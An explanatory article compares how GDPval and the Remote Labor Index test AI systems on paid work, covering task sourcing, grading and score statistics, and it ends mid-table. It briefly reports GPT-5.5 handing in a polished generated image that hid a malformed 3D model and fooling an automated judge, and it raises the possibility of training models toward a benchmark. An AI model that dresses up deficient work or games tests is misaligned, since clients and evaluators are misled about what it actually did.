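# AI evaluations built from real paid work: why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

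## Two tests of AI on paid work, and the question they bear on

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index evaluate how well AI does the kind of work people are paid to do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published GDPval in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, published the Remote Labor Index a month later. Both evaluations give an AI system a job that a professional has already completed, and human evaluators compare the AI's work against the professional's.

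The results looked incompatible. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the best system tested, Manus, completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. Press coverage was similarly divided. Transformer published *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, and about a month later Jones (2025) published *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. Both scores have since risen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.5, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported 15.8% on the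 Remote Labor Index for Anthropic's Fable 5.

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025. It had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the choice of models does not explain the gap. The gap must come from differences between the tests in the jobs, the judging, or the tools available to the AI.

### The parts of a work test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. In an exam-style benchmark, the tasks are questions and the rule is an answer key. A benchmark built from paid work needs more components, and a project from the Remote Labor Index shows most of them.

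A client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted the same ring with a marquise cut, which is a long oval with pointed ends. The brief, meaning the written description of the work, calls for a new 3D model of the ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. A reference photo and a table of specifications come with it as input files. The finished work product that someone hands over at the end is the deliverable. A professional jeweller's model and pictures exist for this job, and they serve as the reference deliverable, against which evaluators judge whatever the AI produces. (Patwardhan and colleagues write "request" where Mazeika and colleagues write "brief"; the word here is "brief" for both.)

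A model such as GPT-5 is a trained system that takes in text and images and produces text. On its own it cannot open a 3D modelling program. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or even a whole desktop. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and feeds the result of each action back to it until the model stops or the time or money runs out. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) warn that the details of a scaffold can make a large difference to performance. A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, even when a league table lists only the model.

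Someone then has to judge the quality of the ring. One method is a rubric, a list of separate criteria on which a deliverable earns partial credit. A rubric for the ring might give one point each for the marquise cut, the rose-gold picture and the yellow-gold picture. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for their projects and dropped them because a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Fable 5's ring is a fair example of this problem. It was much better than those of earlier AI systems, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety did not think it acceptable as finished work.

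Both tests therefore base their headline figures on human comparisons of whole deliverables. GDPval reports the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which an expert rates the AI deliverable as good as or better than the human one. Its 2025 results come from the gold subset, a set of 220 published tasks. The Remote Labor Index reports the automation rate, the share of projects in which evaluators find the AI deliverable at least as good as the human one and acceptable to a reasonable client. An automated judge, an AI system that grades in place of people, is cheaper than human evaluators but less trustworthy.

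### Why the exams stopped being enough

For some years the usual way to measure a language model was to set it an exam. Most models did badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of undergraduate-level knowledge, when it came out in 2020. By the autumn of 2024, Transformer notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were close to acing it. Harder exams followed, and models are now scoring near the top of these too. On its September 2026 launch page, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When the best systems all score near the top of a benchmark, it is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish a good system from a better one.

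Work-based tests can also become saturated. Brand and Burnham already described GDPval in February 2026 as the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed. OpenAI now also reports results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The economy changed much more slowly than AI's exam scores. Mazeika and colleagues start from this mismatch, noting that AI has progressed rapidly on tests of knowledge and reasoning but that it is unclear how this progress turns into economic value or automation.

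"Small effects" needs a qualification for freelance markets, where the Remote Labor Index gets most of its projects. The Chinese business site Huxiu collected the figures in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Managers of Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, told investors that AI was cutting into contracts of 500 dollars or less, a range that covers at least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the whole market also fell by 19.1%, and AI may not be the only reason. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, describes shifting demand, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Freelance work has clearly changed, but the labour market has not seen the general upheaval that a near-perfect exam score might lead one to expect.

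### Measurement error or diffusion lag

The mismatch has two standard explanations, measurement error and diffusion lag. If the cause is measurement error, benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in real work, and the economic effects are small because the usable ability is small. If it is diffusion lag, the ability is real but organisations are slow to use it.

Automated grading on the Remote Labor Index overstated GPT-5.5's performance. One of the index's architecture projects calls for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a malformed, untextured mass. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety had built an automated judge for such work and tuned it to match the human pass rate on earlier models. The judge passed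 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times the 6.25% that human evaluators passed.

Scores can also mislead even when the grading is accurate. A task may leave out what makes the job hard, such as working out what the client wants, so an accurate score is weak evidence of how well the AI would do the job. Much of the debate over GDPval is about this subtler error.

Electricity is the standard example of diffusion lag. Factory owners who bought their first electric motors often put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around separate motors for separate machines. The economic historian Paul David used this example in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. Patwardhan and colleagues cite him and give diffusion lag as a reason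 for building GDPval. They argue that if a technology takes years or decades to spread, adoption rates and growth figures are lagging indicators, and a direct test of ability can give earlier warning.

The two explanations are compatible, and a good deal of evidence fits either. Jones reports a survey by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory in which 40% of 1,150 American workers said they had received "workslop", or low-quality AI-generated work, in the past month. The AI may have been incapable of the work, or it may have been capable but colleagues had not yet learned how to use it or when to check it, and a survey of recipients cannot show which.

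A test built from real jobs should help show whether exam scores overstate AI's ability (measurement error) or adoption is slow (diffusion lag). AI would do much worse on such a test than on exams in the first case, and about as well in the second. In the autumn of 2025, it did well on GDPval and very poorly on the Remote Labor Index. Those who believe in measurement error can dismiss GDPval as too much like an exam, while those who believe in diffusion lag can dismiss the Remote Labor Index as a collection of unusually awkward jobs. Which side is right depends on why the two tests disagree.

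### Three things that "real work" can mean

Part of the trouble is the phrase itself. Designers of these tests use "real work" for at least three different things.

"Real paid work" can mean tasks that experts write from past work, as in GDPval. Its contributors, who had 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks typical of their occupations and supplied the deliverables. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices and find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. Brand and Burnham describe such tasks as "devised by experts", while Patwardhan and colleagues stress that each one is based on actual work product. Both descriptions seem fair, since the tasks come from real work but an expert wrote each brief for the test. With this method, designers can choose which occupations to cover,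 but they rely on each expert's idea of what is typical.

Paid work can also mean a project that a client commissioned and a professional delivered. Most of the Remote Labor Index consists of these. Freelancers sold the researchers samples of their past jobs, each with its brief, input files and deliverable. Payment is good evidence that somebody wanted the work done, and an expert's judgement that a task is representative can't fully replace it. But the AI may not get the same material the freelancer had, because the freelancers assembled the samples afterwards and the researchers cleaned them up.

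APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, puts an agent in a simulated workplace with made-up company files and software. Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks. In one task, the agent must value the payments shareholders would receive if a company turned itself into a real-estate investment trust, and it has to find the right documents among files on unrelated companies and projects. No client ordered that valuation, but the cluttered files resemble an ordinary employee's computer more closely than the tidy folder of a GDPval task does.

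None of the three lets the AI ask the client a question. Brand and Burnham point out that all these benchmarks are one-shot, meaning that the AI gets a single brief and returns a single set of files. Transformer similarly complains that GDPval's self-contained projects miss what happens between tasks, such as meetings and the slow building of trust.

### Where the two designs differ

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ in more than where their tasks come from. The table lists the main differences as of 2025.

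| Design choice | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts write them from their own work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Question for the judges | Which deliverable is better, or do they tie? | Is the AI's at least as good, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Specification | Full context, often with guidance on approach and format | A brief and the files needed for the job |
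| Average time for a human | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, graphics |
| Set-up of the AI | Chat product, or model with web search and code tools | Ready-made agent, or model in a desktop or command-line scaffold |

Any of these differences could lower one score or raise the other, and the two tests differ in all these ways at once. The freelance projects are longer than the GDPval tasks, but they also require different files, and their judges answer a different question. Comparing 47.6% with 2.5% cannot show which difference matters. Better evidence comes from within each test, where sometimes only one feature varies. Patwardhan and colleagues, for instance, shortened the task briefs without changing the jobs, had experts grade GPT-5 again, and found that it did worse.

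## How GDPval builds and scores its tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. To build it, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These sectors range from real estate and leasing (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together account for about three-quarters of the economy. In each sector, the researchers chose the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Retail trade supplied only four, so the benchmark covers 44 occupations.

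### Choosing the occupations

Total wages are headcount times average pay, so a large occupation can qualify without high pay. The list includes lawyers and financial managers, but also order clerks, concierges and recreation workers. OpenAI placed each occupation in the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, which led to some odd groupings, such as private detectives under retail.

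GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, regardless of its total wages. Registered nurses in the United States earn about $323 billion a year in total and concierges $1.8 billion, but each occupation has five tasks in the gold subset. A GDPval score is therefore an average that weights occupations equally. It does not estimate the share of wages or GDP that AI could earn, though the name might suggest this.

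To decide which occupations were mainly digital, Patwardhan and colleagues used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task 1 if it was primarily digital or knowledge work and 0 if it was primarily manual or physical. They also gave each task a weight, which is the average of its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance after dividing each rating by its maximum. The occupation's digital score follows from these:

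digital score = sum of (weight × label) ÷ sum of weights

An occupation needed a score of at least 0.60. Counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified, with 0.64. GPT-4o labelled 10 of their 16 tasks as digital, including explaining rental fees, but labelled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. "Digital" evidently meant little more than "not physical", since registered nurses scored 0.81 and customer service representatives 1.00, although both jobs involve much talking to patients or customers.

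### From brief to deliverable

The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in the occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten and paid at least $40 an hour. Each expert drew on work from their own career, wrote the brief, attached any files the job needed and supplied the finished product. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), that product could be an existing piece of work or a similar one made for the task. The experts had to leave out confidential material, and they replaced any that reviewers found with realistic fictional material.

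Patwardhan and colleagues printed one task on a conference poster. The worker is a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new and prospective members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The task is to write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that shows the other concierges how to enter a reservation for such a stay. The brief includes two Word documents, one with the steps and one with the screenshots. The PDF must be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for print and screen. The brief also specifies the document's users and purpose.

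The expert's own PDF serves as the reference deliverable. An AI attempting the task already has most of the content in the two Word files, so it mainly has to put it in order, lay it out well and miss nothing. Other tasks need more invention. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, a mechanical engineer must design a test bench for a cable-winding system and deliver a 3D model with a slide presentation.

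Before a task entered the benchmark, an OpenAI model screened it for faults such as missing files or work that looked like it would take only five minutes. Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements, someone from the occupation judged whether it was typical, and a third reviewer worked with the task's author until the task was good enough. The reviewer from the occupation also had to confirm that a colleague could do the task with the context provided. A test needs that check, but it tends to exclude jobs in which the worker must first find out what is wanted or where the information is.

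The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the briefs and input files for the 220 tasks in the gold subset, which experts rated 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation. The gold subset covers 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks, or 14%.

### What the tasks leave out

GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that workers have but rarely write down. It also excludes tasks that depend on personally identifiable information, proprietary software, or communication between people.

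The golf-club task shows how much of the work this removes. The club's reservation software appears only in screenshots, and somebody has already written out the steps. Whoever first worked out those steps had to use the software, and probably had to ask colleagues about cases it did not handle, but the AI's job begins after that. OpenAI gives a similar example of a lawyer who may have to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write.

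These exclusions come on top of the 60% rule, so GDPval covers less of each occupation than its digital score implies. A customer service representative's conversations with customers count towards the occupation's digital score of 1.00, but GDPval has no live customer for the AI to talk to. A model could match human representatives on every GDPval task without being tested on the main part of their job.

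### Blind comparison

OpenAI recruited additional experts to judge work from their own occupations. Each judge gets the brief, the input files and unlabelled deliverables from people and AI models, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. The rubrics that experts wrote for the tasks mainly guide OpenAI's automated judge.

In the 2025 tests, each model attempted every gold-subset task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues did not use the cheaper automated judge for any of their 2025 headline scores.

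The grading was not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders could sometimes have guessed that a piece of work came from an AI and let a bias for or against AI affect their judgment.

The human side has an advantage too, because the person who made the reference deliverable also wrote the brief and so knew exactly what it meant. OpenAI treats 50% as parity with experts, but an equally skilled professional working from the brief alone might score somewhat below that.

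### The results in 2025

OpenAI has an interest in how its models compare with rivals on its own test, so the results are somewhat more credible because a rival, Claude Opus 4.1, came first with 47.6%. Among OpenAI's own models, Patwardhan and colleagues give 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Human experts graded all of these. OpenAI's figures vary slightly between publications. Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives 13.7% for GPT-4o, counting wins and ties.

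The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors. Results also varied by occupation, with several models near parity in some and all of them far behind in others. The occupation results don't reliably show that AI is ready for one occupation and hopeless at another, because the gold subset has only five tasks per occupation, and grading the same five tasks many times does not make them more typical of the job. The sector results have a better basis, but it is still only 20 or 25 tasks each.

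The judges' written reasons show where the models lost. Patwardhan and colleagues read them, found three broad kinds of failure, and had a model sort the comments into these kinds and their subtypes. The table adds up the subtypes for each model and gives the totals as percentages of all that model's samples.

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
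| Formatting errors or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Missed instructions are the largest group of failures for every model. Typically the AI left out content, a picture or a whole file that the brief had asked for. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide deliverables promised in their responses. These failures are surprisingly basic given how explicit the briefs are, and they look easier to fix than a lack of professional knowledge.

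But the failures labelled in the table add up to only about 15% of Claude's samples, and Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so most of its losses involved none of these failures. In those cases, the judge presumably often thought the professional had done the job better.

Patwardhan and colleagues published the final, peer-reviewed version of GDPval at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The headline scores did not change, but the account of the failures did. In the 2025 preprint, they wrote that Claude lost most often by not following instructions, that GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors, and that Grok was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors. The final version adds a detailed table that fits poorly with the claims about GPT-5 and Grok. In the table, GPT-5 failed to follow instructions more often than it made formatting errors, and Grok made more factual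 errors than Claude. The final version also corrects the description of Claude's 47.6% from "just over half" of the tasks to "just under half".

### Higher scores, and more ties

OpenAI first passed parity in December 2025 with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% for the model, "according to expert human judges", and 74.1% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 but did not say who the judges were.

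| Model | Announced | Wins or ties | Wins only | Judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (for comparison) | December 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% | Human experts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% | Human experts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% | Human experts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | – | Not named | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% | – | Not named | OpenAI |

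GDPval's wins-only rate deserves more attention than it usually gets. Epoch AI, which takes its GDPval results from OpenAI's public leaderboard, notes that the leaderboard lists both wins alone and wins plus ties, but the launch announcements lead with the combined rate. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the combined rate rose by 32 percentage points. Wins accounted for 14 of those points and ties for the other 18, as ties went from about 3% of comparisons to 21%.

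More ties could mean that the AI's work had become harder to tell apart from the professional's, or that judges had become readier to call a draw. OpenAI did not discuss the increase in ties in its announcement. The improvement is real under either explanation, because GPT-5.2 lost only 29% of its comparisons, while GPT-5 had lost 61%. On a version of the measure without ties, the score rose from 37.1% to 61.0%. Still, GPT-5.2's result can be described as beating or tying professionals 70.9% of the time or as beating them half the time, and the two descriptions give rather different impressions.

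It is unclear whether human experts or OpenAI's automated judge graded GPT-5.4. If experts did, its 83.0% is comparable with earlier scores. If the automated judge did, the score is an estimate of how experts would have graded it, and such estimates can be far too high for a new model, as the Center for AI Safety found with GPT-5.5. Either way, small differences at this level probably mean little. GPT-5.4 scored a point higher than the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro and less than two points lower than GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9%.

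OpenAI's models may simply have become better at GDPval rather than at work in general. In 2025 OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to test whether training could raise the score, and it did. This shows that the score responds to targeted training, though not that OpenAI trained any released model on the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI also has strong commercial reasons to train its models on spreadsheets, slides and reports. Such training would make the models more useful for that kind of work, but it might not help much with jobs unlike GDPval's tasks.

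### Two different second versions

The gold subset is public, so other organisations can run the tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does so under the name GDPval-AA. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company released Stirrup, an open-source scaffold that can run the tasks on any model. Stirrup puts the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code, and gives it a command line, file access, web search and a tool that fetches the text of web pages. The model decides which tools to use and works over many turns until it has produced the deliverable.

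Using a common scaffold compares models more fairly than the 2025 tests did, when Claude, Gemini and Grok ran in their makers' chat products and OpenAI's models had a separate set of tools. But Artificial Analysis also does its own grading instead of using the expert judges behind OpenAI's 2025 results, so its scores cannot be added to the series that runs from 47.6% to 84.9%.

GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, is a separate benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its tasks come from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while generating 22% less output. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and IBTimes UK reported the gains but not the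 absolute scores or who graded the work.

A gain of 6.2 points shows that one model is better than another, but not how close either comes to a professional. Outsiders can inspect the tasks in the gold subset, but not those in an internal benchmark. The internal benchmark's projects are longer, and some are in design, so OpenAI has moved its own test towards the kind of work that makes up much of the Remote Labor Index.

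## How the Remote Labor Index builds and scores its projects

For the Remote Labor Index, researchers bought finished freelance jobs, whereas OpenAI had experts write tasks typical of their occupations for GDPval. Scale AI said at the launch that a freelance project comes with a brief, a price and a deliverable, so researchers can use it to test whether an AI could replace the freelancer for the whole job, not just help with parts of it.

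### Buying old jobs

Upwork sorts its work into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded those unsuited to a standardised test, such as photography and customer service, and posted a job advert for each of the remaining 43. They recruited 358 freelancers with verified accounts, who on average had done 89 jobs on Upwork and earned $23,364 there. The freelancers supplied 550 past projects at prices from $15 to $200, averaging $41.

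The researchers also looked beyond Upwork's categories and found 33 pieces of digital work online whose makers gave permission and said how long the work had taken and what it was worth. Another seven projects came from freelancers hired to supply unusual samples or do custom work. With the 207 projects from the Upwork adverts, that makes 247, but the final set has 240, and the paper does not explain the difference. By either count, roughly 85% of the projects came through the adverts. Some of the others may never have had an outside client, so "commissioned project" describes most of the index but not all of it.

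The researchers checked that each project's files were complete and that the human's work met the brief. They replaced client names and logos with invented ones and put every brief under the same three headings: the work, the material provided and the deliverables. They dropped projects they could not complete or could not display in the web-based viewer that evaluators use.

Fewer than half of the 550 projects passed the filtering, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's categories. Mazeika and colleagues say that the filtering "slightly shifted" the mix of projects. That seems to understate the change, since some 20 eligible categories have no project in the final set. One of them is accounting and bookkeeping, which is closer to GDPval's office tasks than most of the work that remains.

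The sellers reported how long each project took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the average cost to $632.60. The most expensive cost $22,500, nearly a sixth of the $143,991 total. Scale AI describes that total as what the freelancers earned. This is only roughly right, because some sellers estimated a fair price for redoing the work, and about 5% of the projects have no price.

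Ten projects are public, and the other 230 are private so that AI developers cannot train on them. The public projects seem to count toward the scores, although according to both the paper and Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the scores come from the 230 private projects. A score of 2.5% is exactly 6 projects out of 240, but 5.75 out of 230, and the other scores at launch also fit 240. Training on all ten public projects could raise an agent's score by at most about four percentage points. This could not have affected the launch scores, because the researchers had not yet published the ten projects when the agents attempted them.

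### What willing sellers may do to the sample

The Upwork projects include only work that freelancers were willing and legally able to sell, and whose files they had kept. Freelancers could not sell work if their contract gave the client ownership or required secrecy. These conditions favour jobs that end in a tidy set of files over long-running work for one client, which fits Brand and Burnham's description of the tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained.

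The effect on difficulty is harder to guess. Freelancers picking a sample of past work will probably choose a job that went well, which makes the reference deliverable better than the average freelancer's work and harder for an AI to match. The review stage has a similar effect, because the researchers kept a project only if the human deliverable completed it. Human professionals therefore succeed on every project in the benchmark, although clients who hire freelancers on Upwork sometimes get bad work. To learn how often a typical freelancer would pass, the researchers would have to give the same briefs to a second group of freelancers.

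Other parts of the selection may make the index easier than the market. The researchers removed projects with missing information, but real clients often leave information out. The low price may also have kept away specialists with plenty of well-paid work, since $41 is about a fifth of the median project's cost and gave them little reason to search through old files. If so, the reference deliverables may be less impressive than the best work on the platform.

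Two comparisons offer some evidence on whether the sample is unusual. Mazeika and colleagues looked at 275 completed jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found an average completion time close to that of their own projects. The sellers' Upwork records allow a rough check too. Their 89 jobs and 2,341 hours come to about 26 hours per job, compared with 28.9 hours for index projects. But their earnings come to only $263 per job, less than half the average price of an index project. Estimated prices and projects from outside Upwork may explain part of this difference. It is also what one would expect if sellers had offered their better-paid work.

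Selection by category probably matters more than selection by seller. One advert per category gives small categories the same chance to supply projects as large ones, much as GDPval gives concierges as many tasks as nurses. Mazeika and colleagues note that jobs on Upwork lean more towards software than the list of categories does, and software is one of the things AI does best. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. A random sample of Upwork jobs would probably have produced a higher score in 2025. The automation rate therefore applies only to this collection of projects, not to freelance work as a whole.

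### A verdict on the whole job

To score a project, an evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and the human deliverable, and then opens the AI's files. The evaluator must judge as a reasonable client would, give written reasons and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI deliverable satisfies the brief less well than the human one, or its quality is much lower, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
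2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human one, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the same standard as verdict 2 and is also better overall than the human one.

The second and third verdicts both count as a pass. Three evaluators work independently and the majority decides, though two are enough if they agree. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. They could spend up to 20 minutes on a project but needed 11.4 on average, because they could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. A GDPval comparison took more than an hour. Short reviews were often enough in 2025 because many of the AI deliverables had glaring faults, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

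The Mega Merge project shows why Mazeika and colleagues gave up on rubrics. The client wanted a browser game in which players combine falling objects into bigger ones. The brief is almost a rubric. It requires the game to be smaller than 5 MB, work with both mouse and touch, show the score at the top, preview the next object, and play a sound when two objects merge. An agent could meet all of these requirements with a game that looks like a school exercise, and the evaluators saw web games that worked but had graphics below professional standard. A rubric could include a line for "professional graphics", but grading it would require the same overall judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

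Mazeika and colleagues compare their method to the way reviewers assess scientific papers or grant applications. However, the automation rate doesn't measure progress below the pass mark, because a game that is nearly good enough and an empty folder both count as failures.

### Ranking the failures

For that reason the index has a second measure, an Elo score like those used in chess. Evaluators compare two AI agents' deliverables for the same project, using the human deliverable as a guide. They judge which is closer to something a client would accept and which has the higher overall quality. The score uses the first judgment if either agent failed the project and the second if both passed. An agent can therefore gain points on a project it failed if its work was closer to acceptable than the other agent's.

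The researchers compared each pair of agents on at least ten projects, with a median of 25, and added the comparisons between agents and humans. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number for its strength and finds the numbers that best match the observed results. They fixed the human baseline at 1,000 and chose the scale so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For agents A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the model's prediction is:

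probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

At launch, Manus had the highest Elo score, 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, 411. A 98-point lead means a 64% chance that evaluators would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's on a given project. Manus's automation rate of 2.5% and Gemini's of 0.8% are based on only six and two passing projects, so the Elo scores are much better evidence that Manus was ahead.

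The Elo score is a poorer measure of how far the agents were from professionals. Manus's rating is 491 points below the human baseline, which the Elo formula converts to a 5.6% chance of beating the human, more than twice its actual pass rate. This is probably because a single set of ratings has to fit all the comparisons at once, including those between two agents that both failed.

### From 6 projects to 38

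When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later passed nine, and Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork scaffold, passed ten. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models, all of which beat that score. The table converts the published rates into numbers of projects and adds 95% Wilson intervals. Scale Labs publishes no intervals for the automation rate.

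| Agent | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |

The intervals treat the 240 projects as a random sample from a larger pool of similar jobs. On that assumption, Manus's six passes are consistent with a true pass rate of about 1% to 5%, and Fable 5's 38 passes with a rate of about 12% to 21%. These intervals are far apart, so luck in the choice of projects cannot explain the rise.

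Smaller differences are less reliable. Every agent attempts the same projects, so a comparison between two agents depends on the projects that only one of them passed. Opus 4.8 passed five more projects than GPT-5.5. Even if it also passed everything GPT-5.5 did, two equally good agents would end up that far apart about 6% of the time, and with any other overlap the evidence for Opus would be weaker. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is more reliable. Even if the two had no passed project in common, a lead that large would arise by chance only about once in 40 times. The 2025 rankings are the least reliable, because all the agents in them passed between two and six projects, and even the difference between first and last could easily be luck.

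The same caution applies to Gemini 3 Pro's surprisingly low score of 1.25%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* pointed out that several much older systems scored higher, but 1.25% is three projects, against six for the Manus agent of 2025. Scale Labs also lists GPT-5.2 twice, at 2.5% with medium reasoning effort and 2.08% in its default setting, a difference of one project.

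Mistakes by evaluators are a separate source of error. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues checked every pass by hand, so false passes should be rare. Two of them also examined 50 randomly chosen projects for false failures and found no acceptable work that evaluators had rejected. But finding none in such a small sample is still compatible with a false-failure rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the headline score of 2.5%. This check alone therefore cannot rule out a launch score a few points higher, though it provides no evidence of one.

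Fable 5 has two published scores, 16.1% and a later 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1% on 6 July, as did The Decoder, which explained that evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government acted over a cybersecurity problem shortly after the model's release in early June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July. The first score means 35 passes out of 218, and it would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects. The second matches 38 passes out of 240, which implies that Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22. The 0.3-point revision is much smaller than the uncertainty from having only 240 projects.

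The Center for AI Safety says that the top score rose in under eight months, but that is the time between publications. The work itself was done about a year apart, since Manus produced the vast majority of its deliverables in June 2025 and Fable 5 came out in June 2026. The newer agents also had better software and larger budgets, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

People have drawn different conclusions from the index as scores have risen. In October 2025, Scale AI wrote that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. By July 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was asking what would happen to online employment when the score reached 80%. Scale AI's reading was fair for the agents it had tested, but it soon went out of date. Clark's question is also reasonable, but a handful of scores, with a change of set-up in the middle, is a weak basis for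 predicting when or whether agents will reach 80%. The July update covered only GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so 15.8% is not a reliable estimate of what the best agents can do now.

### The same models on both tests

Three OpenAI models have scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The table uses OpenAI's published figures for GDPval and Scale Labs' figures for the index.

| Model | GDPval: wins or ties | Remote Labor Index: automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
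|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort on the index) | 70.9% | 2.5% | 6 |
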